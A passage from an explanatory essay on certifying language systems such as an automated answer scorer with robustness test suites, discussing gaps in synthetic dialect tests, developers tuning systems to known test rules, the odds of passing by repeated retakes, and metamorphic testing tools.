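A suite covers only the dimensions its designers chose. Tan and colleagues list dozens of possibilities, including idioms, emojis and levels of formality, and a good score on word endings is little evidence of how a system handles any of them. Some dimensions are also hard to test by changing the text. In a second case study, on detecting violent posts, Tan and colleagues write that a system should respond differently to a reclaimed slur depending on whether the writer belongs to the group it describes. The same words can then have two correct labels, so a test must also vary the information the system has about the writer.

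Synthetic dialect may also differ from what speakers write. In Singapore, the ministry could ask speakers of the colloquial variety to review the altered answers, and it could add real scripts by these students to the test.

Developers can also train a system to pass the tests. Han's experiments with Korean dialect showed that a system can score very well on word forms that its training rules cover and poorly on those they leave out. A regulator can withhold some rules as well as the test texts, then compare the system's scores on changes made by familiar rules with its scores on changes made by the withheld ones.

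Secrecy does not stop a developer from retaking the test until a scorer passes by luck. Suppose a scorer's true average is 0.86 and its true worst-case score is 0.66, so it should fail the 20% threshold. If each test uses 500 new answers and measures the average exactly, the scorer has about a 9% chance of passing. Its chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts is about 62%. A regulator should limit the number of attempts or require a repeat test after a pass.

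Tan and colleagues exclude raw language models from their framework because it is unclear how to define good performance for a model without a specific task. They expect regulators to certify complete systems, such as one that answers customers' questions, rather than the general-purpose models inside them. A scorer built from a current chat model can still fit this approach if the ministry tests the whole system, including the model's marking instruction. Cho and colleagues keep the instruction fixed and alter only the text. A result from this method applies to that instruction, so the ministry would have to repeat the tests if the supplier changed the instruction or the model.

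Tan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no concrete standards or certification programmes existed yet for such tests, but they expected these to follow. Research tools have developed since then, though *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software behind Cho and colleagues' experiments, still calls metamorphic testing of large language models underexplored. The software is free to use and extend, but a regulator would still have to decide which of its 36 relations a system must satisfy and how many violations to allow.
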